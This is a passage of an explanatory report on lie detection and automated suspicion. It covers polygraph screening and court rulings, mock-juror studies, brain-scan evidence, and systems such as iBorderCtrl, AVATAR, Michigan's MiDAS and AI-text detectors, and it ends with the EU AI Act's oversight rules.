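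Suspicion could also spread if people stopped agreeing about who is honest. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a community whose members use reputation to decide whom to help. When some members could spread deceptive reports, reputations stopped being consistent and cooperation collapsed. Detectors that gave conflicting verdicts might do similar damage even if nobody meant to deceive. A single detector would keep reputations consistent, but it would give everyone the same wrong opinion of the people it misjudged.

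The fear is more plausible for private conversation than for public claims. *Effects of deception in social networks* (Iñiguez, Govezensky and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulation in which selfish lies break a network of relationships into fragments, and notes that people usually consider white lies far less destructive. Forethought's tools check public claims, so they would seldom encounter white lies. A lie detector on a phone, however, could flag a polite compliment, even a sincere one.

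## Polygraphs and brain scans in courts and security agencies

The polygraph, the best-known lie detector, has been around for about a century. US security agencies use it to help decide who may see classified information, while most American courts refuse to admit its results as evidence. Both policies assume that people believe in it. Agencies expect employees who believe in the polygraph to confess, and courts fear that jurors who believe in it would stop judging witnesses for themselves.

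### How a polygraph examination works

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. No bodily reaction is unique to lying, so the examiner compares the reactions to different kinds of question. Chief Justice K. G. Balakrishnan describes the most common method, the control-question technique, in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka*, a 2010 ruling of India's Supreme Court. Relevant questions concern the matter under investigation, such as whether the person took a file home. Control questions concern wrongdoing in general, and the examiner expects even honest people to answer them with an uneasy, false denial. In theory, innocent people react more strongly to the control questions and guilty people to the relevant ones. The examiner gives each reaction a positive or negative score and compares the total with a standard value.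 The result is "truth", "deception" or "uncertain".

A polygraph takes its measurements automatically, and software can also score the charts. But *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, found that computer scoring had not yet delivered the greater accuracy it promised. The examiner still interviews the person beforehand, chooses the questions and sets the mood of the session. People who defer to a polygraph result therefore defer to an examiner's opinion as well as to a machine.

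### Screening for spies

The US Department of Energy, which runs nuclear weapons laboratories, had asked the National Research Council for the review because the department was using the polygraph to screen its staff. The council estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which tested people about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. It concluded that such tests can distinguish lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection".

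Screening is harder because the examiner has no incident to ask about and has to use general questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Someone who once described a difficult week at work to a spouse may not know the truthful answer.

To illustrate screening, the council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the same measure as the area under the curve (AUC) in the slider experiments. It is the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person. An agency can set the pass mark to catch most of the spies or to clear most of the loyal employees. The last three rows are calculated from the council's figures.

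| | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Loyal employees who fail for each spy caught | about 200 | about 20 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

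At the first setting, failing the test multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by five. That makes it much more informative than a "lie" verdict from the weekend-plans classifier, which multiplied the odds of a lie by 1.7. Still, 99.5% of the people who fail are not spies, because only one employee in 1,000 is a spy. At the second setting, the test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

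The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 for polygraphs in laboratory data and expected accuracy to be lower in the field. People can also learn to distort their readings, for instance by deliberately reacting to the control questions, and trained spies have the most reason to learn how.

Some innocent people may be more likely than others to fail the test. The council cites evidence that truthful people can react as liars do if others believe they are guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group. An employee might therefore fail because colleagues already suspect them, and the failure would then seem to confirm the suspicion.

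### Why agencies kept testing

The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. The Department of Energy reduced its programme but did not end it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the number of employees the department screened fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007. Testing a tenth as many people produces about a tenth as many false accusations. But the number of innocent people who fail for each spy caught falls only if spies are more common in the most sensitive jobs, which is plausible but hard to check.

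Polygraph screening can also be useful to agencies even if it is inaccurate, as long as people believe it works. The National Research Council thought that screening probably deters some employees from breaking security rules, discourages some risky people from applying, and leads others to admit what they have done.

Brian O'Neill spent 27 years at the CIA, took about a dozen polygraph tests and later oversaw the vetting of staff. In his essay *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026), he writes that the test is powerful because it creates conditions in which people confess. In his account, an examiner suggests that a chart shows something odd, and a strong applicant then volunteers a minor security lapse, an undeclared relationship or drug use from decades earlier.

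Admissions provide real information however accurate the polygraph chart is, but they do not show that the test finds spies. The people most likely to confess are those who believe in the machine and have little to hide, and neither may be true of a trained spy. The council also found that agencies had no stable agreement on what counts as a correct result, so an admission unrelated to the question could count as either a success or a failure.

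Believing that the polygraph is highly accurate makes it a better deterrent, but can also lead officials to relax other precautions. At the second setting in the table, passing the test lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245. A pass is therefore almost no evidence of loyalty, and an agency that treated it as proof might watch its spies less closely. To get the benefits without this danger, employees would have to believe in the polygraph more than their managers did.

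The council advised agencies that kept screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for a decision about someone's job. O'Neill describes a looser practice. Agencies do not regard the result as conclusive, but he knows of clearances they halted after an examiner noticed strong reactions to questions about drugs or foreign contacts, without any documented disqualifying behaviour.

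Private employers in the United States have much less freedom to use polygraphs. According to Balakrishnan, the government's acceptance of the polygraph encouraged companies to test their own staff, and Congress responded with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. The Act bars most private employers from requiring or asking workers and job applicants to take a lie-detector test. Its exceptions include security firms and investigations of specific losses such as thefts. It does not cover government agencies, which can still reject applicants over a polygraph test.

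### *United States v. Scheffer*

Edward Scheffer was an American airman who worked as an undercover informant on drug cases. In April 1992 he gave a urine sample and, before the results came back, took a polygraph test run by Air Force investigators. The examiner saw no sign of deception when Scheffer denied having used drugs since joining the Air Force. The sample later tested positive for methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he had not knowingly taken the drug and asked to use the polygraph result as supporting evidence. The judge refused because a military rule of evidence bars all polygraph results, and the court-martial convicted him.

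The US Supreme Court upheld the rule by eight votes to one in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Justice Clarence Thomas gave three reasons. First, experts disagreed about the polygraph's reliability, with estimates ranging from 87% accuracy to little better than a coin toss. Second, disputes over each test would distract from the question of guilt. Third, jurors might give too much weight to an examiner with scientific credentials. Thomas wrote that the polygraph's "aura of infallibility" could lead them to abandon their duty to judge who was telling the truth.

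Only three other justices joined Thomas on the argument about jurors, so it lacked a majority. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for himself and the other three justices in the majority, agreed with the dissent that the argument demeaned jurors. He accepted the ban because experts and courts still disagreed about the polygraph's reliability, though he doubted that a total ban was wise.

Kennedy and the lone dissenter, Justice John Paul Stevens, also saw an inconsistency in the government calling the polygraph too inaccurate for court while using it for vital security decisions. The Department of Defense alone had run more than 400,000 tests between 1981 and 1997. Thomas answered that these uses have less severe consequences than a criminal trial, which addresses the stakes but not the accuracy. A failed test is more likely to be right about a defendant than about an employee in routine screening,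 because the polygraph does best when the questions concern a specific event, as they do in a trial, and because liars are far more common among people accused of a crime than spies are among government employees.

Stevens argued that a passed test like Scheffer's deserved particular trust, because innocent people fail the polygraph more often than guilty people pass it. He is right when guilty and innocent defendants are about equally common. If most defendants are guilty, a pass can be less reliable than a fail. A defence lawyer could also have a client tested privately and mention the result only if it was favourable, but that objection does not apply to Scheffer, because the government tested him.

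Stevens argued that courts already admit evidence weaker than polygraphs, citing a staged-crime experiment with 20 groups of four people, each including one culprit. Excluding inconclusive results, a polygraph examiner was right in 95% of cases and an eyewitness in 64%. But the examiner was looking for one culprit among four, which is easier than deciding whether a single defendant is lying.

### Mock jurors and the polygraph

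Experiments with mock jurors give little support to the fear that a polygraph result would overwhelm a jury. In two experiments, Cavoukian and Heslegrave (1980), in *Admissibility of Polygraph Evidence in Court*, asked 400 visitors to a Canadian science museum to decide hypothetical cases. Some participants learned that a polygraph test had indicated that the accused was innocent, which is the kind of evidence Scheffer wanted to use. They rated the accused as less guilty than other participants did, but their ratings did not come close to "probably not guilty". A caution from the judge slightly reduced the effect. Stevens cited this research in his dissent but reported a stronger finding, that expert testimony about the polygraph's limits eliminated the effect.

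Later studies found even less deference. Myers and Arbuthnot (1997), in *Polygraph Testimony And Juror Judgments*, showed mock juries a videotaped trial for rape and murder. One version had no polygraph evidence, one included a control-question test, and one included a guilty-knowledge test, which looks for signs that a suspect recognises details of the crime. Verdicts did not differ between the versions, whether participants decided alone or as juries. Participants tended to say that the polygraph had influenced them less than equally doubtful evidence such as eyewitness testimony.

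Lyle, Karr and Craig (2014), in *Effects of Media Portrayal on Mock Jurors' Use of Deceptive Polygraph Evidence*, told mock jurors that someone had failed a polygraph test. This information affected verdicts in a divorce case but not in cases of drunk driving, driving on drugs or vehicular homicide. Divorce courts require less proof than criminal courts, so weak evidence may more easily change the verdict there. An effect in only one of four kinds of case could also be due to chance.

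In *Expert testimony on the polygraph test* (2010), 190 people read one of five versions of a transcript from a child sexual abuse trial. One version had no polygraph evidence. The others had testimony from a polygraph examiner, either alone or with an expert who defended the test, an expert who criticised it, or both. Participants put the polygraph's accuracy at about 65%. Compared with people who read the version without polygraph evidence, only those who read the critical expert's testimony without the defending expert's differed in their judgements of guilt.

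An estimate of 65% is far from an aura of infallibility. It is lower than the 70% that Stevens took from the polygraph's critics, though higher than the coin-toss accuracy that Thomas quoted from the same critics. If tests about specific incidents are as accurate as the National Research Council's laboratory data suggest, jurors who ignore them are relying on them too little, which is the opposite of the mistake Thomas feared. Participants in Loconte and colleagues' slider experiment similarly relied too little on the accurate detector.

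One weakness of the experiments is that their verdicts could not send anyone to prison. Real jurors might rely heavily on a machine's result to make a hard decision easier, or they might examine it more carefully because so much depends on it.

### Mock jurors and brain scans

People may doubt the polygraph because they have heard it is unreliable, so a newer machine could have more influence. *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision-Making* (McCabe, Castel and Rhodes, 2011) tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity across the brain. Some researchers and companies have promoted fMRI as a lie detector, on the theory that certain brain regions are more active when a person lies.

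*Brain scans could influence jurors more than other forms of evidence* (Jarrett, 2011) describes an experiment in which 330 students at Colorado State University read a two-page summary of the trial of a man accused of killing his estranged wife and her lover. In one version, an expert testified that frontal areas of the defendant's brain were more active when he denied the killings than when he answered other questions truthfully. Other versions had similar testimony about a polygraph or facial temperature, or had no lie-detection evidence.

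With the brain scan, 76% of participants considered the defendant guilty, compared with 47 to 53% in the other versions. The scan changed about one verdict in four, while the polygraph made little difference. In a further version, cross-examination raised doubts about the scan's reliability, and guilty verdicts fell to about the level without any lie-detection evidence.

Smethurst, Wilson and Collins (2015), in *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Jury Decision Making*, gave the same case to 32 British students. The students first decided alone, then discussed the case and agreed on a verdict in groups of two to six, and finally decided alone again. The brain scan had the opposite effect.

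| Share of guilty verdicts | Brain scan | Polygraph | No lie-detection evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCabe and colleagues, deciding alone | 76% | 47–53% | 47–53% |
| Smethurst and colleagues, before discussion | 33% | 64% | 44% |
| Smethurst and colleagues, group verdict | 17% | 73% | 22% |
| Smethurst and colleagues, after discussion | 17% | 64% | 33% |

The British study is too small to overturn the American result. Before the discussion, the differences between the three kinds of evidence could have been due to chance. Smethurst and colleagues report a significant difference between the group verdicts, but they counted each person separately even though everyone in a group had to agree. Their percentages imply that the guilty verdicts came from only two pairs of people, one in the brain-scan condition and one in the condition without lie-detection evidence. The study was a pilot, and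 the effect of deliberation on how people use this kind of evidence is still unknown.

It is also unclear why the scan persuaded the American students. According to Smethurst and colleagues, McCabe and colleagues suggested that a scan seems to link biology to behaviour more directly than a polygraph does. The picture of the brain may also have mattered, since the testimony mentioned one, at least as Smethurst and colleagues reprint it. But *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011) found, in four experiments on whether a defendant's mental state reduced his guilt, that brain images had no effect beyond that of spoken testimony about neuroscience. The scan's novelty may be a better explanation. If so, its influence would fade as people learned about its failures.

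Criticism from a witness or a lawyer reduced reliance on the evidence in both the brain-scan experiment and the 2010 polygraph experiment, while the judge's caution in the Canadian study had less effect. Trials guard against overreliance because opposing lawyers are paid to challenge the evidence, but the vetting that O'Neill describes has no similar safeguard. If people are to see lie-detector results at all, it is probably safer for them to see the results in a courtroom than in a personnel office.

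### Brain tests in India

Indian police went further than American police and used brain tests in criminal investigations. The Brain Electrical Activation Profile test records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp while the person sees or hears words, pictures and sounds, some connected with the crime. One wave, the P300, appears when the brain recognises something as significant. The test therefore checks for recognition rather than lying, and an innocent person may recognise details of a crime from the news, a police interview or having witnessed it.

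In June 2008 a trial court in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé, relying partly on a brain test that supposedly showed she remembered poisoning him. American courts had been more reluctant to rely on such tests. In two murder cases that Balakrishnan discusses, convicted men offered tests by Lawrence Farwell, the inventor of a related method called brain fingerprinting, as evidence that they had no memory of the crime. Iowa's highest court overturned one conviction in 2003 because the prosecution had withheld police reports, and it gave the brain test no weight. In 2005 an Oklahoma court rejected the other man's test because only Farwell's own statement supported it.

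The Indian Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi* in May 2010 that forcing anyone to take a polygraph, a brain test or narcoanalysis (questioning under sedation) violates the constitutional right against self-incrimination and is an unjustified intrusion into mental privacy. Courts had been ordering these tests without the consent of the accused, suspects or witnesses. A government manual had also recommended polygraphs for victims of alleged sexual offences, and the court ruled that nobody could force victims to take the tests either.

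People may still volunteer for a test. They must have access to a lawyer and consent before a magistrate, and an independent agency must carry out the test. Even then, the result is not admissible, though a court may consider evidence that the police later find with its help. For example, if someone's reaction to a question about a buried weapon led the police to the weapon, the prosecution could use the weapon but not the reaction. This rule resembles the National Research Council's advice to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate.

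The court also worried that judges might defer to test results. India does not use juries, so the judge who decides whether to admit a result also decides whether the defendant is guilty. Balakrishnan feared that a judge who had seen an incriminating result might be unable to disregard it, especially under public pressure in a famous case. The mock-juror experiments do not settle whether this fear is justified, because they tested laypeople, none of whom had to disregard a result they had already seen.

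Balakrishnan warned that police could threaten people with a test, and that someone who believed it would extract the truth might incriminate himself to avoid it. US agencies, by contrast, value the polygraph partly for this effect. Some of the rulings under appeal had suggested that the tests could reduce police use of brutal "third degree" interrogations, but the Supreme Court replied that this would only replace one form of improper conduct with another.

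### Hunting for leakers

In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration used polygraphs to look for officials who had talked to journalists. O'Neill reports that it directed a wave of tests across the executive branch in 2025 to expose even minor leaks. In the summer of 2026, investigators tested about 50 military officers and civilian employees of the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior military leaders. Swan, Entous and Haberman report in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* that examiners asked those tested whether they had given the press classified information, including about munitions that the Iran war had depleted.

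The FBI ran similar tests. Lyn (2026), in *FBI director ordered polygraph tests on over 2 dozen staffers*, relays a report by the news outlet MS NOW that Kash Patel, the bureau's director, ordered tests for more than two dozen people, including technology staff and current and former members of his security detail. An FBI spokesman declined to say whether Patel had ordered the tests.

Polygraphs are better suited to leak inquiries than to routine screening because the questions concern a specific event. The share of guilty people may also be higher. If one of 50 people leaked, it is 20 times as high as in the National Research Council's example. But the Pentagon's results were hard to interpret. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* cites two sources who said no one failed the questions about leaking.

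The council's two settings allow a rough estimate of how much that result shows. If none of the 50 people had leaked, a test set to catch most liars would still fail about eight of them on average, and the chance that all 50 would pass is about 1 in 6,000. The examiners were therefore probably using something closer to the cautious setting, at which most liars pass. At that setting, the chance that everyone passes is 82% if nobody leaked and 66% if one person did, so the tests did almost nothing to clear the group.

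There is little evidence on whether the tests made colleagues trust each other less. CBS News and Lyn describe who took the tests and why, but neither quotes staff on how they treated one another afterwards. The only objection from FBI agents that Lyn mentions concerned a criminal investigation into a journalist's story. O'Neill's main criticism is that the tests appear more certain than they are.

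In two reported cases, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expressed distrust of a senior officer by threatening him with a polygraph, which amounted to an accusation without any test result. In 2025, Hegseth shouted at Admiral Christopher Grady, then the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that he would hook him up to a polygraph, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by CBS News. Grady never took a test. Hegseth also threatened Lieutenant General Doug Sims with a polygraph test and later decided against promoting him, though the reports do not establish that he did so because he suspected Sims of leaking.

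General Dan Caine, the chairman at the time of the 2026 tests, did not take one, so the burden fell on his subordinates and other officials. This weakens the argument that testing a whole group is fairer because it singles nobody out. CBS News notes that federal law and Pentagon rules require consent in some cases, such as when investigators want to resolve serious information from a security investigation. Consent offers limited protection if colleagues and superiors read a refusal as a sign of guilt.

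An official who passes the questions about leaks may not regain trust either. The Pentagon's examiners also asked in depth about other national security matters. O'Neill saw applicants lose some of their reputation for trustworthiness by volunteering small lapses that would not have disqualified them, and an official cleared of leaking could lose trust the same way.

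## Automated suspicion at borders, benefit offices and universities

A polygraph test takes at least an hour and a half, so an agency can examine only so many people. Software doesn't have this limit, and governments and universities have used it to check travellers, benefit claimants and students, most of whom they had no reason to suspect. Some of these systems are lie detectors that analyse a face or a voice. Others infer dishonesty from records or writing style. MiDAS, which the US state of Michigan introduced in 2013, compared unemployment claims with employers' payroll reports. AI-text detectors estimate from the wording of an essay whether a chatbot wrote it.

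All of these systems make mistakes, but the harm has depended largely on what the organisation did when nobody questioned a flag. An American border kiosk flagged more than a third of answers but did little damage, because officers were free to ignore it and often did. In Michigan, failing to answer a questionnaire could lead to a finding of fraud.

### iBorderCtrl

The European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019. Before the trip, a traveller would answer questions from an animated border guard on webcam. Software checked 38 measurements of the face and eyes for signs of deception. At the border, a guard scanned the traveller's code and saw a score out of 100. According to *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021), EU law prohibits automated decisions of this kind, so a guard had to verify the result.

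The published accuracy figures come from a small experiment. For *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018) had 32 volunteers pack a suitcase. Seventeen took on a false identity and carried a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs, while the other 15 told the truth. The researchers trained the software on 30 people, tested it on the remaining two, and did this nine times with different pairs. On average, it correctly classified 75.55% of a truthful person's interview and 73.66% of a deceptive person's.

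The individual results behind those averages ranged from 10% to 100%. If each verdict had been based on how the software classified most of the interview, it would have been right in seven of the nine tests on deceptive people and six of the nine on truthful people, with two more tied. The researchers also report accuracy of about 96%, but for that test they had trained the software on other moments from the same interviews. Each volunteer was either truthful or deceptive throughout, so the software could do well by recognising the person.

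Even at the published accuracy rates, such a detector is poorly suited to borders because few travellers lie about anything that matters. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 travellers are lying. The software would flag about 74 of them, along with 2,421 honest people, so only 3% of the people it flagged would be lying.

For The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a reporter took the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary and answered all 16 questions truthfully. The software judged four of her answers false and gave her a score of 48. Four false flags is about what an honest traveller should expect from 16 questions if each honest answer has a 24.45% chance of being flagged.

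The Hungarian officer told her that the system suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. She learned her result only by formally requesting it under European privacy law. Travellers did not usually see their results, so people a guard turned away would seldom have known whether the interview had counted against them.

The project's official accounts would not have revealed the mistake. CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the EU's summary of the research, describes extensive pilots in three countries and "promising results" but gives no accuracy figures. The European Commission's answer in *Parliamentary question* (2020) relayed the project's statement that the trials had involved only its own staff, which is hard to reconcile with the reporter's experience.

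Patrick Breyer, a civil liberties activist who later became a member of the European Parliament, sued for the documents in March 2019. He writes in *iBorderCtrl* that the Commission admitted the project had not measured what share of people the software classified as liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it was wrong more often about some groups. In 2021 an EU court gave him access to general discussion of the technology's reliability and ethics, but ruled that commercial interests protected the details of this particular system, including its false positives. He lost his appeal in 2023.

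The project concedes in its FAQ, quoted in Techdirt's *EU funded automated deception detection border security project concludes* (2023), that a false flag could prejudice the guard who meets the traveller afterwards. It also says there are no plans to use the system at EU borders. But according to AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl*, a later EU project called TRESSPASS developed an interview module that looks for insincerity or nervousness in people's facial expressions, gestures and posture.

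### AVATAR

Researchers at the University of Arizona developed the American counterpart, a kiosk called AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real-Time). A face on a screen asks questions while sensors record the traveller's voice, eyes and movements. Claims about its accuracy vary widely. One of its developers told Security Today (2011) that its laboratory accuracy was about 89%. Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use* puts the researchers' claim at 60 to 75%, and Airport Technology gives 80 to 85% for a commercial version.

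The highest figure, 94.47%, comes from Elkins, Derrick and Gariup (2012), in *The Voice and Eye Gaze Behavior of an Imposter*. They asked 37 border guards to pass through a mock checkpoint. Four of the guards had visas with a false date of birth and instructions to plant a bomb. The software flagged all four, along with two innocent guards. Labelling every guard innocent would have been 89% accurate. The researchers derived the rule for spotting imposters from the same guards and report no test of it on anyone else.

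A later pilot in Ottawa had 82 volunteers, half of them carrying pretend drugs. According to San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018), eye-tracking worked best there because the mock smugglers avoided looking at a picture of drugs on the screen. The article gives no accuracy figure.

The most informative trial took place at Nogales, on Arizona's border with Mexico, in 2011 and 2012. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, describes 258 interviews with people applying for faster border crossings. All had passed background checks, and officers rarely rejected anyone at the interview. The AVATAR kiosk analysed only their voices, comparing each answer with the applicant's normal speech. A tablet then showed an officer every answer, coloured by its supposed risk.

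The kiosk flagged 34% of answers in the first round and 39% in the second, or about five per applicant. In one interview it flagged 16 of 21. The researchers did not test whether the flags were correct, but most were probably false alarms, since there were so many and the applicants had already passed other checks.

Officers made little use of them. Nobody had trained them formally, and some did not know that the tablet application existed. One thought that "voice quality" meant how well the microphone had picked up the answer. The kiosk played no part in deciding applications, so applicants lost little from its errors beyond the time they spent talking to it. Few officers were in a position to recognise a mistake, so they had not protected anyone by spotting one.

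The kiosk's promoters also later described its output in stronger terms. In Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station*, Aaron Elkins, one of its developers, said it was designed only to pick out anomalies in the voice that an officer might ask about, not to show that someone was lying. By 2018, his university was calling it a lie-detecting kiosk, and he considered it fully ready for use at borders. It was not in official use at the time, and according to Privacy International, the US Department of Homeland Security found it too slow.

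### Voice analysis and risk scores in British benefits

In 2007, British councils began testing voice-risk analysis on people claiming help with rent and council tax. According to ITPro's *Lie detectors to combat benefit fraud*, the software checked callers' voices for changes, and operators trained in questioning and behavioural analysis decided whether a claim needed further action. The Department for Work and Pensions judged the first seven pilots a success and offered £1.5 million for 15 more projects.

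That early success is hard to interpret. If callers withdraw their claims because they know a lie detector is listening, the council saves money whether or not the software works, just as a polygraph can produce confessions without detecting lies. Some who withdraw may be honest people who find the call intimidating. Adams, Oldfield and colleagues asked staff and claimants in four of the later pilot areas about their experiences, but those accounts cannot show how often the software was right.

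O'Shea and colleagues, who were promoting their own lie detector based on facial analysis, wrote that voice stress analysis in general performs no better than chance. The DWP dropped voice-risk analysis in 2010, after the larger trial did not provide convincing support for it.

The department now scores claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, using claimants' data instead of their voices. A high score predicts fraud but does not show that the claimant has said anything false. According to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, staff review the cases after the software scores them. But Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department has admitted one tool, in use for nearly five years, works less well than expected and flags too many claims by people from overseas. Staff can clear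 a claimant after a flag, but they cannot undo the delay or the extra scrutiny. If they see only flagged cases, they also cannot easily notice that the software flags one group too often.

### MiDAS

Michigan went furthest in letting software reach the conclusion. From October 2013 until the summer of 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, searched for differences between what unemployed people reported and what employers reported about them. Many of the differences came from the system's own arithmetic. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the weeks when they had truthfully claimed to be out of work.

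MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had deliberately given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If no answer arrived within about ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without anyone on staff reviewing the case. The state then demanded the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the debt from wages and tax refunds.

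People could appeal, but many first heard of the accusation when the state took their money, after the deadline for appeals had passed. Their lawyers noticed the pattern, and a lawsuit in 2015 helped to force a review. In 2017 the state agency published figures that separate findings made by software alone from those in which staff played some part.

| | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
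|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of about 22,000 fully automated findings put the error rate at 93%, the figure most accounts of the scandal repeat. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in 2024. The state had already refunded about $20 million.

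Findings that involved staff were wrong far less often, but nearly half of them were still wrong. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because cases were not randomly assigned to them.

### AI-text detectors

Chatbot use is far more common among students than smuggling is among travellers, so most flags from a good text detector may well be correct. Suppose that students hand in 100,000 essays, 30,000 of them written by a chatbot. A detector that catches 80% of those essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce 24,000 correct flags and 700 false ones. About 97% of its flags will be correct, but the honest students who wrote the other 700 essays will still be wrongly suspected.

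Turnitin, which sells the best-known detector, puts its false-positive rate below 1% for documents it rates at least 20% AI-written. Results from independent tests vary widely by product. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared several detectors in 2025 and found that the best commercial one wrongly flagged almost no human writing, while an open-source one did far worse. In a 2023 test, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers, probably because the writers' plainer vocabulary made the text easier to predict.

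Even a low rate of false flags per essay also adds up over a degree. At 1%, a student who hands in 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. A student whose style often triggers the detector may be falsely flagged several times.

The case of Australian Catholic University shows how staff can come to treat an automated score as evidence. The broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said these figures were substantially overstated but acknowledged dismissing about a quarter of referrals after investigation. Some students had to hand over handwritten notes and their internet search histories to show they had done the work. The university took six months to clear one nursing student, whose transcript was missing results while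 she applied for jobs.

The university said that it dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence, and it stopped using the detector in March 2025. Students in those cases were still investigated first, and anyone without notes or old drafts might struggle to defend themselves.

The effect on trust is harder to measure, and most of the evidence comes from interviews and news reports. In May 2025 *The New York Times* described a student in Houston who received a zero after a detector flagged her essay. She won the marks back with 15 pages of screenshots and notes, then began recording her screen while she worked. Other students now keep similar records before anyone has accused them. Students interviewed by the education researcher Jiahui Luo complained that they had to disclose how they used AI, while their teachers were much less open about how they judged it.

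These habits could reassure a teacher who doubts a particular student. They also mean a student expects suspicion from the start of an assignment. Abolishing detectors would not restore the earlier relationship, because chatbots have given teachers a reason for doubt. A teacher without a detector may rely instead on an impression of the student's writing, which the student would find just as hard to rebut.

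### From a score to a finding

The border trials and the Michigan scandal differ most in what happened by default. At Nogales, a flag had no effect until an officer acted on it, whereas in Michigan a flag became a fraud finding unless somebody intervened, and often neither the claimant nor the staff knew that they needed to. An organisation can switch from the first default to the second without improving the software, by setting a deadline after which the flag stands.

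When guilt is the default, the accused must prove their innocence, and they may have no evidence. An unemployed worker could at least ask a former employer for weekly pay records. The reporter at the Hungarian border could not have shown that her face had moved for an innocent reason, and she did not know which answers the software had doubted. Students can produce drafts only if they kept them, and a student who did cheat can fabricate drafts.

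Staff could correct these errors, but they often lack the time. Officers at Nogales interviewed eight to ten people a day for about 20 minutes each, and extra questions for one applicant made the others wait. They had to tap each answer the kiosk flagged to see the reason, sometimes a dozen times per interview. Also, nobody could tell them how often the flags were right.

Officers can also have more incentive to follow a flag than to override it, since they may have to explain letting a flagged smuggler through but will seldom have to explain delaying an honest traveller. Political pressure may not correct this. In *Borderline decisions?*, Minkin and Brandner (2024) point out that iBorderCtrl was meant for people from outside the EU, so EU citizens could support it knowing it would never test them. Minkin and Brandner also expect an unreliable system to reduce trust in the police, particularly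 among people already wary of surveillance.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows lie detectors at borders but regulates them. It classifies polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk when police, border or asylum authorities use them. Suppliers of high-risk systems must test and document them, declare their accuracy and design them so that people can oversee them. The same category covers software that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, so these rules would apply to a European system like MiDAS.

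The Act is stricter about emotion recognition at work and in education. It defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. AlgorithmWatch notes that the ban does not cover migration. A university therefore may not use a webcam to infer whether a student is anxious, but a border authority may do so with an asylum seeker if it meets the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

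The ban does not cover AI-text detectors because an essay is not biometric data. The high-risk list includes software for detecting forbidden behaviour by students during tests, but it is unclear whether this extends to essays written at home.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, postpones that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. The ban on inferring emotions at work and in education is already in force.

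The Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Authorities that use such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only when a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by matching a face to a database, so this rule does not cover lie detectors.

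### Whether human review would work

In the experiments on overriding a detector, most people who saw a "lie" verdict they had not asked for still believed the speaker, so the results do not suggest that reviewers will accept every flag. But these participants had little to lose by missing a lie. A border guard or fraud officer may have more to lose, and could defer to the detector much more.

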